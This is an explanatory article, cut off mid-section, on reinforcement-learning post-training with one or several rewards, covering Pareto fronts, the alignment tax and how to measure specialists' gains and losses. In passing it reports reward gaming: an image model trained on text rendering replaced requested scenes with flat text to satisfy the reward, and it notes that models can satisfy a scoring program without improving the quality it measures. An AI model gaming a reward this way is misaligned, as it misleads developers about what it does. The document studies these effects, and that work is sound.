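# Training a model on one reward or on several: what is gained, what is lost and how to measure it

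## Rewards, specialists and trade-offs

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers adjust a language model or an image generator after its initial training. They choose a reward, a number computed for each output, and training changes the model so that its outputs score higher. The reward seldom covers everything users care about, and a model trained heavily on one reward often gets worse at things it does not measure. A developer who wants several qualities in one model can either train on all the rewards together or train one model per reward and combine the models afterwards.

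If a developer wants a maths assistant to give correct, clear and brief answers but rewards only brevity, the highest-scoring answer to any question is an empty one. A correct answer scores no higher than a wrong one of the same length, and showing the working, which makes an answer clearer and often makes it correct, only lowers the score.

Few developers would go that far, but milder versions can go wrong in the same direction. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to solve maths problems in fewer tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). A right answer earned one point plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and a wrong answer earned nothing, apart from a point that either could earn for correct formatting. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition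 problems, using an average of 5,553 tokens per answer. One run ended at 84.4% and 2,255 tokens, which many users would accept. Another run with the same reward but a different random seed ended at 59.6% and 591 tokens. When the team also put length pressure on wrong answers, accuracy collapsed at all three strengths they tried, the weakest of which was a thirtieth of the bonus.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) made a similar comparison and also found that rewarding short wrong answers lowered accuracy, but in this case the answers became longer. The paper's proposed explanation is that short wrong answers and long correct ones received similar rewards.

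### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and so, by multiplication, to every whole output. Reinforcement learning shifts these probabilities. The training program takes a prompt, samples outputs from the model, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Then it does the same again, for hundreds or thousands of steps. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that all methods of this family try to raise, the expected reward:

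$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the model as a probability distribution over outputs, and $R(y)$ for the reward of output $y$. The gradient of this quantity has a convenient form:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$$

For each sampled output, training finds the parameter change that would make that output more probable, then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the output's reward. Because the model is never shown a right answer, training can only strengthen what the model already sometimes produces.

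A raw reward makes a noisy signal, because a score of 0.7 means little until one knows what the model usually gets on that prompt. The older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict this. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and compares each output with other outputs for the same prompt. The program samples a group of outputs, 64 per question in the original work, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

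$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result is the output's advantage, which weights every token of that output in the update. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), when the reward checks correctness, the model's outputs become more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

Suppose the group holds four answers of 100, 300, 500 and 700 tokens, and only the two longest are correct. A correctness reward of 1 or 0 gives the long answers an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. A brevity reward of minus one point per token gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, from shortest to longest. The same four samples therefore push the model towards the longer answers under the first reward and the shorter ones under the second. If all four answers were correct, the correctness reward would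 give each an advantage of 0, while the brevity advantages would stay the same.

Most set-ups also hold the model near its starting point with a KL penalty, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually of the model as it stood when this training began. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs of the model in training, of $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model comes to favour outputs that were unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty puts a price on drift in general and does not single out any ability for protection. Since the program computes it on the training prompts, a model can stay fairly close to the reference by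 this measure and still lose a skill that those prompts never exercise.

### Specialists and joint training

An objective is a quality one cares about, measured by average reward or some other test. For the maths assistant, a developer can compute a reward for brevity by counting tokens, and one for correctness wherever a program can check the final answer. Clarity has no such formula, so the developer would need human ratings or a second model that predicts them.

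The base model is the model from which all compared training runs start. A specialist is a model trained from the base model on only one reward, and joint training means training one model on several rewards in the same run. Both runs that Lee and colleagues made with the short-answer bonus were joint training, because the reward also included correctness. One of these runs collapsed even though correctness was rewarded throughout.

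A specialist also doesn't have to get worse at other tasks. *DeepSeekMath* used only English maths questions like those in the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks for reinforcement learning. The model's score on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, and its score on CMATH, a Chinese test outside that training set, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. These are all maths tests, though, so they give little evidence of how the training affected the model's prose.

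The update needs a single number per output, so joint training usually involves scalarization, turning several rewards into one. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

$$r=w_1\,r_{\text{correct}}+w_2\,r_{\text{clear}}+w_3\,r_{\text{brief}}$$

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes adding the rewards together and applying GRPO to the total as the usual practice. This is not always safe. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) predicts that a plain weighted sum of its conciseness reward and correctness would make response length collapse, and it rewards conciseness only when the answer is right.

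### Dominance and the Pareto front

With two or more objectives, models can't always be ranked from best to worst. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front of a set of models consists of those that no other model in the set dominates. The table shows four models from the experiment by Lee and colleagues. One is the untrained base, and the other three were trained with the same reward. More correct answers and fewer tokens are better.

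| Model | Correct on MATH-500 | Mean tokens per answer | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88.8% | 5,553 | none |
| Stable run, step 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 | none |
| Collapsed run, step 800 | 67.8% | 970 | none |
| Collapsed run, step 1,000 | 55.8% | 984 | collapsed run, step 800 |

The first three rows form the Pareto front, since between any two of them, one is more accurate and the other is briefer. The last row is not on the front, because 200 steps earlier the same run had produced a model that was 12 points more accurate and 14 tokens briefer. The difference in length is probably noise, but a 12-point drop on 500 problems is not, so the extra training reduced accuracy without making the output any shorter.

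A model can be on the Pareto front without being good. The collapsed run's final model, at 59.6% and 591 tokens, would join the front if added to the table, because nothing else there is as short. A model that returned only empty answers would also join it, with 0% correct at zero tokens. The brevity-only assistant from the opening example is therefore Pareto optimal. Picking one model from a front requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for each token saved. Researchers who want to compare whole sets of models often use a summary number, most commonly hypervolume, which is the volume of score space that a set covers above a chosen reference point.

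### Real trade-offs and avoidable losses

When accuracy falls after training for brevity, the two may conflict, or the training run may have lost accuracy unnecessarily. Both can be true. Even if the best attainable models must give up some accuracy to be briefer, a particular run can still produce a model that is worse than another attainable model on one measure and no better on the other.

For maths answers, there is evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and brevity when answers are already short. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a study of length penalties, accuracy collapsed once answers fell below the length the model needed. Longer answers can often be shortened without losing accuracy. An experiment in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got 57.2% correct and used 1,109 tokens per answer. Reinforcement learning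 without a length penalty brought it to 70% and 672 tokens, and with the penalty it reached 71.2% and 405. The last model was more accurate and briefer than the other two, so the base model was not on the attainable front. But this does not show that answers could be shortened further without losing accuracy.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues more broadly that brevity and accuracy go together. For instance, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model averaged 477 tokens on the MATH-500 answers it got right and 815 on those it got wrong. This is weaker evidence than a training run, because hard problems presumably lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. The pattern could therefore hold even if shortening a given answer did not make it more accurate.

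The two questions also need different evidence. To show that a loss was avoidable, it is enough to find one model that does as well on the trained reward and better on the measure that fell. Lee and colleagues come close to providing such a model for their own stable run. Their final method adjusts the strength of the brevity bonus during training, reducing it when accuracy drops. It cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62%, to roughly 2,100, with accuracy they call comparable to the base model's. If the accuracy is comparable, answers that short did not require the 4.4-point loss seen in the stable run.

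Showing that a trade-off is real is harder, since it means ruling out models nobody has trained. Researchers can only plot the front of the models they have. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) plots the gain on a targeted value against the side effects on other values, using checkpoints saved during training. It compares supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The two methods produced fronts in different regions of the plot. A front drawn from one method's checkpoints describes only that method on that model, and another method may well go past it.

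### The alignment tax

Much of the early discussion of such losses used the term "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the published version, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano used the term for what is lost by insisting on an AI system that is aligned with human values. Askell and colleagues measured it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) by testing models with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The small models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

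The best-known historical case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI reported in March 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then, with PPO, on a reward model that predicted which outputs people would prefer. People preferred the results, but scores on standard tests fell. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 69.75 on the reading test SQuADv2 and 39.93 on translation from French to English. After PPO, it scored 51.95 and 26.58. Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text raised the scores to 69.93 and 36.76 with little change in what people preferred, so most of that loss was avoidable. Strengthening the KL penalty did not prevent the losses on a smaller model, where even a coefficient 100 times the default left lower scores on SQuADv2 and DROP,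 another reading test, and also reduced the reward.

The repair did not work as well on every test as it did on those two. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08, and the added text raised it only to 15.23. Most of the drop came before reinforcement learning, since the model trained on demonstrations, from which PPO started, already scored 15.79.

Lin and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), found that the tax grew as the reward rose. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after training gave the best trade-off front between reward and tax among the remedies they compared. By then the term had narrowed from any sacrifice made for alignment to a loss of test scores. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, calls this loss a performance tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, to distinguish it from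 the money and time that alignment takes. He notes that it can be negative. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards.

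## How to measure what a specialist gained and lost

The measured change in a model's scores after training depends on how the researchers sampled from both versions, which tests they ran and which earlier model they used for comparison. Different choices can make the same specialist appear to have improved or regressed, so it is best to settle them before seeing any results.

### Setting up the comparison

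Measurement starts with the base model and the settings used to sample from it. For a language model, these include the prompt format, the length limit and the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. Every later model should run under the same settings, which must also suit the base model, or almost any training will seem to help. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found reported scores for the base models that were well below the official figures. As a result, it was unclear in most of the papers how much the training had helped. A baseline that is too low also hides losses, because a model that has got worse can still score above it.

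Researchers should next list the objectives, again before training, because if they choose them afterwards they may unintentionally pick the ones on which their model did well. They should then score every model on every objective, including those a specialist's reward ignored, since regressions are most likely there.

Some of the tests should be ones that no run used as a reward. A model can learn to satisfy a scoring program without improving the quality that the program is meant to measure, and a separate test of that quality can reveal this. Raw scores and their uncertainty should be reported before any percentages or averages.

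### A table of models and objectives

The natural format is a table with models as rows and objectives as columns. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, give one for four specialists. They trained each specialist for 300 steps on maths problems, starting from an internal Cohere model with about 30 billion parameters. They tested the models on three competitions not used in training (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025), sampling 50 answers to each problem.

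Accuracy is the share of final answers that match the official one. The next three columns come from a judge, the language model Gemma 4 31B. It grades whether the steps are valid (reasoning correctness), whether the answer includes an independent check (verification) and whether it avoids wasted work (efficiency). Each grade is a penalty of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, and the score is one minus the penalty. Conciseness depends only on length and falls from 1 for an empty answer to 0.75 for one of 16,384 tokens.

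| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning correctness | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.7109 | 0.7551 | 0.6501 | 0.6429 | 0.7847 |
| Reasoning-correctness specialist | 0.7515 | 0.8117 | 0.6609 | 0.6304 | 0.7919 |
| Verification specialist | 0.7432 | 0.8255 | 0.7902 | 0.5612 | 0.7602 |
| Efficiency specialist | 0.6285 | 0.6881 | 0.5008 | 0.7827 | 0.8402 |
| Conciseness specialist | 0.7111 | 0.7694 | 0.5834 | 0.6732 | 0.8131 |

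Each row shows what one kind of training did. The efficiency specialist gained 14.0 points (of 0.01 each) on efficiency and 5.6 on conciseness, but lost 8.2 on accuracy, 6.7 on reasoning correctness and 14.9 on verification.

Reading down a column shows that the specialist trained for an objective isn't always the best at it. The verification specialist has the highest score for reasoning correctness, and the efficiency specialist is more concise than the conciseness specialist. The conciseness specialist was rewarded for brevity only when its answer was correct, which probably limited how much it shortened its answers. Its accuracy stayed level with the base model's.

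The accuracy column is stronger evidence than the next three. Accuracy was scored against official answers, but the judge that scored the other three also supplied the training rewards, so some of the gains there may be specific to that judge. The judge also graded clarity, but the table leaves it out because training for clarity produced no meaningful improvement and the team dropped that specialist. Without that column, we can't tell whether the efficiency specialist's answers became harder to follow.

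### Retained gain

Points in different columns are hard to compare. Losing 8 points of accuracy means 8 fewer correct answers in every hundred. Losing 15 points of verification is what would happen if the judge's penalty rose from 0.3 to 0.7 on about three answers in eight. To put the objectives on a common scale, Jang and colleagues divide each change by the change that specialist training achieved:

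$$G=\frac{J(\text{model})-J(\text{base})}{J(\text{specialist})-J(\text{base})}\times 100\%$$

Here $J$ is the average score on one objective, and the specialist is whichever one serves as the reference for that objective. This is the retained gain. The base model has 0%, a model that matches the reference specialist has 100%, and a negative value is a regression. The team devised it to judge models that combine several specialists, but also reports it for the specialists themselves. These are the efficiency specialist's three losses:

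| Objective | Efficiency specialist's change | Reference specialist's gain | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.0824 | +0.0406 | −202.8% |
| Reasoning correctness | −0.0670 | +0.0566 | −118.5% |
| Verification | −0.1493 | +0.1401 | −106.5% |

(Dividing the rounded scores gives slightly different percentages.)

The retained gain of −202.8% corresponds to a drop in accuracy from the base model's 71.1% to 62.9%, a loss of 8.2 points, or a little under an eighth. That is a serious regression, but it could be mistaken for a collapse because the percentage is so large, mainly because the best specialist had gained only 4.1 points. Retained gain also ranks the losses differently from raw points. Verification lost the most points but has the least negative percentage of the three, because its loss is divided by the verification specialist's 14-point gain.

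Averages of these percentages also depend on how much the reference specialists gained. Across all five objectives, the efficiency specialist's average retained gain is −45.6%. If the reference specialist had gained twice as much accuracy, that average would be about −25%, with no change to the efficiency specialist. The ratio becomes meaningless if a reference specialist gains almost nothing, and its sign flips if that specialist falls below the base model. A jointly trained model with an accuracy of 0.559 has a retained gain of −457.9% in one of the paper's tables and −373.4% in another, because the tables use different reference specialists.

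A value above 100% means that a model beat the reference specialist. On reasoning correctness, the verification specialist reaches 124.4%, with a score of 0.8255 against the reference's 0.8117. The paper defines the reference as the best available specialist, but here it used the specialist trained on reasoning correctness. Under that definition, the verification specialist would be at 100% and the reasoning-correctness specialist at about 80%.

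A specialist's score comes from one training run, and a related reward may teach the same skill better, so the score is not an upper limit. In the team's pilot runs, specialists trained on the judge's grades for reasoning became stronger at maths than one trained directly on right and wrong answers. The team suggests that this is because the judge's grades give denser feedback. Under GRPO, for instance, the grades can still distinguish between the answers in a group when all of them are wrong. The 100% mark for accuracy is therefore the score of a model trained on reasoning grades.

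### How much of a difference is noise

The −202.8% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 33.7 percentage points. Most of this comes from the denominator, the 4.1-point gain, which is rather imprecise. The 8.2-point loss is many times larger than its own standard error, so the uncertainty is mainly about the size of the loss relative to the gain.

These standard errors come from evaluating the same trained models repeatedly on the same problems. They therefore leave out the luck involved in which problems the competitions happened to contain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

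$$\text{total variance}=\text{data variance}+\text{prediction variance}$$

Prediction variance arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and averaging over many answers reduces it. Data variance arises because another equally good set of questions would have given a different score, and sampling more answers to the same questions does not reveal it. The three competitions have 90 problems in total. For a model that solves 71% of them, the choice of problems alone could produce a standard error of up to 4.8 points, about ten times the figures the team gives for raw accuracy.

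Comparing two models question by question usually gives a smaller error in the difference between their scores than treating the scores as unrelated, because the models tend to fail on the same questions. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant without pairing. Pairing the answers by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

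Standard errors of this kind also leave out variation between training runs. Training the efficiency specialist again with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model, but Jang and colleagues trained each specialist only once. They did repeat one of their combined models, and its accuracy over three runs ranged from 0.7405 to 0.7507. That difference of about one percentage point corresponds to a range in retained gain from 89% to 120%.

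Published estimates of this variation differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed, which affected the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data, made results vary about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs whose average scores were within about 2 points of each other, with most of the variation on individual tests coming from the evaluation. Researchers probably need to measure this variation in their own set-up.

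*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) shows why variation between seeds matters for claims about losses. AI coding agents trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with three seeds per agent. The untrained model scored 65.0 on code. With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, the final models averaged 63.9, but the standard deviation between seeds was 6.9, so the difference is no evidence of a regression. With Claude Code, the maths score fell from 65.3 to an average of 58.7, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Three runs do not firmly establish even that drop. The same models' gain on code, from 65.0 to 70.5 with a standard deviation of 1.7, is much better supported.

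### Which baseline to use

Repeating runs does not help if the comparison is with the wrong model. Image generators are a good example because one sampling setting has an unusually large effect.

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. With classifier-free guidance, the sampler makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and then amplifies the change the prompt made. This usually makes images look better and follow the prompt more closely, so most people use it by default. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance, and compares its method, also called DiffusionNFT, with FlowGRPO, a version of GRPO for this type of model.

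The table shows four of their specialists. GenEval tests whether an image contains the right combination of objects, the text-rendering score tests whether written words appear correctly, and PickScore predicts which images people will prefer.

| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 |
| Base model with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
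| FlowGRPO, trained on GenEval | 0.97 | 0.30 | 21.78 |
| DiffusionNFT, trained on GenEval | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 |
| FlowGRPO, trained on text rendering | 0.66 (with guidance) | 0.96 | 21.94 (with guidance) |
| DiffusionNFT, trained on text rendering | 0.54 (with guidance) | 0.97 | 21.63 (with guidance) |

The score of 0.30 for text rendering comes from a paper about DiffusionNFT, but it belongs to FlowGRPO, the method used for comparison. That model's GenEval score of 0.97 shows that it was trained on GenEval. DiffusionNFT's own GenEval specialist scored 0.36 for text rendering.

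Whether the specialist's text-rendering score of 0.30 is a gain or a loss depends on the baseline. The specialist started from the base model without guidance, which scored 0.12, so its text rendering improved during training. Someone who had been using the base model with guidance, which scored 0.59, would see a decline. The full results include eight measures, seven of which these two GenEval specialists were not trained on. On all seven, both specialists score above the base model without guidance and below the base model with it.

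Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. Measuring the effect of training requires the same settings before and after, so the relevant figure is 0.12. For choosing between models, the useful comparison is between the best available version of each, which for FlowGRPO may not be the one in the table. Zheng and colleagues also tested the official FlowGRPO model for GenEval, which uses guidance and scored 0.95 on GenEval and 0.66 on text rendering. Both scores are better than the guided base model's, so we can't conclude from the low score of 0.30 that training on GenEval inevitably damages text rendering.

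The last two rows need even more care because the baseline changes within each row. Training only on text rendering had hurt the other measures, so the team turned guidance back on for those columns. DiffusionNFT's GenEval score of 0.54 should therefore be compared with the 0.63 baseline with guidance, which makes it a loss, even though it would look like a large gain over the 0.24 baseline without guidance.

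### Losses that averages hide

Even with the right baseline, a few large improvements can raise the average while most outputs get worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares images one prompt at a time, scoring each image with four reward models. CLIP and ICT mainly measure how well the image matches the prompt, and HPS and HP predict human preferences.

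For each prompt, the four scores form a vector $\mathbf{R}_i$ for the trained model's image and $\mathbf{R}_{i,b}$ for the baseline's. The joint domination rate (JDR) is the share of prompts on which the trained model's image wins on every reward, and the joint collapse rate (JCR) is the share on which it loses on every reward:

$$\mathrm{JDR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathbf{R}_i\succ\mathbf{R}_{i,b}]\qquad \mathrm{JCR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathbf{R}_{i,b}\succ\mathbf{R}_i]$$

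The symbol $\succ$ means "dominates", as in the earlier comparison of models, but here it compares single images. The baseline is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and each row below is a specialist trained from it.

| Trained on | Better than baseline on CLIP | Better on all four rewards | Worse on all four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 47.06% | 7.66% | 10.17% |
| HP | 44.30% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| CLIP | 52.63% | 8.09% | 9.07% |
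| HPS | 37.07% | 8.03% | 3.06% |

The HPS specialist's average CLIP score rose from 0.3372 to 0.3501, yet only 37% of its images beat the baseline on CLIP. This would happen if, for instance, 63 of every 100 images lost 0.02 each and the other 37 gained 0.07 each. The ICT and HP specialists' CLIP averages also rose while fewer than half their images improved. The obvious explanation is that a minority of images gained a lot while most lost a little, although a difference in how the team computed the baseline average could produce the same pattern.

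With the ICT specialist, more images became worse on all four rewards than improved on all four. The average rewards barely show this, because three rose and the fourth, HP, fell only from 0.7754 to 0.7739.

The domination and collapse rates need to be compared with chance. If each reward were an independent coin toss, 6.25% of images would win on all four and another 6.25% would lose on all four, so a domination rate of 8% is only slightly above chance. Adding more rewards automatically lowers both rates. Neither rate measures the size of a change, so a tiny loss on every reward counts as a collapse. Both are most useful when reported alongside the averages.

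Language models allow a similar check when each question has a right answer. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and separately those that went the other way. They argue that one forgotten fact is not made good by learning another. Lucky guesses inflate both counts on multiple-choice tests, so they subtract the flips expected from guessing. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$, the expected share of right-to-wrong flips is

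$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

The fraction estimates how many correct answers were lucky, assuming that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model's average score on a four-option test is 80% both before and after training, but 6% of its answers changed from right to wrong and another 6% from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of the losses, which leaves 4.7% of the questions as apparent forgetting.

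Some of those flips may still be harmless. A model that is unsure of an answer will get it right on some samples and wrong on others, and the correction doesn't account for this. Scoring the base model twice and counting the flips between the two runs would show how many to expect when nothing has changed. The specialized model may also still know the answer but give it in a form the test can't detect. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialized for code might follow its answer to a question about a US president with a block of code, which made the answer hard to extract.

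### Common errors

- Running the base model under settings that suit only the trained model, or changing the baseline from one column to the next without noticing.
- Quoting a score without checking which method and which training reward the row belongs to.
- Reading a retained gain of −200% as a 200% fall in the score.
- Averaging retained gains when one of the denominators is very small.
- Treating a specialist's score as the most that any model could achieve.
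- Taking error bars from repeated evaluations as a guide to what a new training run would produce.
- Counting a higher score from the judge that supplied the reward as independent evidence of improvement.
- Assuming that most outputs improved because the average did.

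## How large the losses have been

Some specialist models have lost most of an ability that their reward did not cover, while others have lost almost nothing or have improved on nearly every test. Runs with the same reward have ended very differently, so the reward alone doesn't determine the outcome.

### Image generators

One of the worst losses in an image generator comes from training on text rendering. In *DiffusionRVGE*, Wang and Pang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one each on GenEval, text rendering and PickScore. They scored every model on these three rewards and five other measures: ClipScore, for the match with the prompt; HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, for human preference; Aesthetic, which predicts how attractive people will find the image regardless of the prompt; and UnifiedReward, a rating from a general-purpose judge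 model.

| Trained on | GenEval | Text rendering | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model with guidance) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.285 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.85 | 5.36 | 3.03 |
| GenEval | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.287 | 21.94 | 0.252 | 0.77 | 5.11 | 3.07 |
| Text rendering | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.236 | 20.32 | 0.198 | −0.93 | 4.65 | 2.00 |
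| PickScore | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.275 | 23.99 | 0.328 | 1.38 | 6.28 | 3.45 |
| Text rendering with a quality floor | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.276 | 22.17 | 0.292 | 0.87 | 5.64 | 3.02 |

The text-rendering specialist is worse than the base model on all seven other measures. Part of the gap could come from guidance, which the base model in the first row uses and the trained models do not. But training made the model worse on at least GenEval and PickScore, because the specialist also scores below the base model without guidance, which got 0.24 and 20.51 on those measures in the results of Zheng and colleagues.

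The specialist often replaced the requested scene with large text on a flat background, which satisfies a reward that checks only the words. To measure how uniform the layouts were, Wang and Pang shrank each image to an 8×8 grid of brightness values and computed the correlation between images made for different prompts. The base model's average was 0.05, and a model that used one fixed layout would approach 1. After 40 updates, the correlation was 0.93 in a run with the main training recipe and 0.52 in a variant. Both runs had already reached 0.97 on text rendering, and both produced flat layouts dominated by text.

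The other two specialists did much less damage. Training on GenEval lowered five of the other seven scores relative to the guided base model, most visibly text rendering, which fell from 0.59 to 0.48. Training on PickScore improved six of the other seven, even though that specialist ran without guidance, and lowered only ClipScore, from 0.285 to 0.275.

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to prevent the flat backgrounds. It isn't a specialist, because its reward also includes image quality:

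$$r=r_{\text{text}}+10\,\min(q-\bar q+m,\,0)$$

Here $q$ is the sum of ClipScore, HPSv2.1 and PickScore/26, $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over the images sampled for the same prompt, and $m$ is a margin. An image loses reward only if its quality is more than $m$ below that average. The team started with a margin of zero, so that the model would learn to keep the scene, and later relaxed it to 0.03 and then 0.06. The resulting model avoided most of the specialist's loss and scored only 0.01 lower than the specialist on text rendering. Its GenEval score was 0.51, compared with 0.15 for the specialist, and its ImageReward was 0.87, compared with −0.93, although neither measure was part of the reward.

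This result took several attempts. Adding PickScore to the reward with a fixed weight preserved the scenes, but the text-rendering score stalled near 0.85. Starting with the loosest margin raised that score to 0.95 within 40 updates, but the model drew everything as a cartoon signboard. PickScore did not reveal this problem because it stayed at the base model's level.

Training on text rendering doesn't always cause losses this large. Wang and Pang's comparison also includes the official FlowGRPO specialist for text rendering, trained from the same base model. It scored 0.92 on text rendering, and its scores were at least slightly higher than the guided base model's on every other measure except Aesthetic, which fell from 5.36 to 5.32.

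Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Flow-Map GRPO*, using generators that need only a few steps per image. They took two base models, MeanFlow and sCM, both built from the image generator FLUX.1-lite, and trained each separately on three rewards with a version of GRPO. Each table cell shows the score before and after training. DeQA rates technical quality, such as sharpness.

| Base model and reward | Trained reward | PickScore | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
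|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sCM, text rendering | 0.49 → 0.89 | 21.50 → 21.56 | 5.47 → 5.40 | 3.75 → 3.78 | 0.575 → 0.348 | 2.67 → 2.71 |
| MeanFlow, text rendering | 0.35 → 0.85 | 21.63 → 21.99 | 5.54 → 5.51 | 4.17 → 4.14 | 0.392 → 0.539 | 2.72 → 2.80 |
| sCM, GenEval | 0.45 → 0.80 | 21.50 → 22.10 | 5.47 → 5.24 | 3.75 → 3.89 | 0.575 → 0.651 | 2.67 → 3.08 |
| MeanFlow, GenEval | 0.50 → 0.85 | 21.63 → 21.82 | 5.54 → 5.39 | 4.17 → 3.21 | 0.392 → 0.643 | 2.72 → 2.87 |
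| sCM, PickScore | 20.35 → 23.48 | 21.50 → 23.81 | 5.47 → 6.04 | 3.75 → 4.23 | 0.575 → 1.260 | 2.67 → 3.34 |
| MeanFlow, PickScore | 20.98 → 23.08 | 21.63 → 23.37 | 5.54 → 6.15 | 4.17 → 4.08 | 0.392 → 1.140 | 2.72 → 3.20 |

When sCM was trained to render text, its ImageReward score fell by about 40%, while three of the other measures rose slightly. MeanFlow's ImageReward score rose under the same reward. After training on GenEval, MeanFlow's DeQA score fell by almost a full point, while sCM's rose. Each result comes from one training seed, so it isn't clear whether these differences are due to the models or to the particular runs.

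Training sCM on PickScore raised all five auxiliary measures, but one of the five is PickScore itself on different prompts, so only four test something other than the reward. MeanFlow improved on three of those four.

*dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports another contrary case. Its base model, FUDOKI, represents an image as a sequence of discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning on GenEval raised the model's GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.93. Five of the measures tracked on a separate set of prompts also rose, and the Aesthetic score fell by what the paper calls a slight amount. Training on PickScore instead of GenEval raised PickScore from 20.87 to 23.00 and improved all the other measures reported.

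Neither of those runs used a KL penalty. When the team repeated the GenEval training with a small one, the model again reached 0.93 after 3,300 steps, and most of the other measures were significantly higher than without the penalty. They also trained FUDOKI, with the penalty, to answer science questions about images. Its accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.1%, and it improved on three of the five other image-understanding tests.

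### Language models trained with reinforcement learning

A reward for correct answers can make a model less likely to say that a question has no answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models with PPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned one point, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned nothing. The team then gave the models unanswerable questions, such as maths problems missing a key fact, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate.

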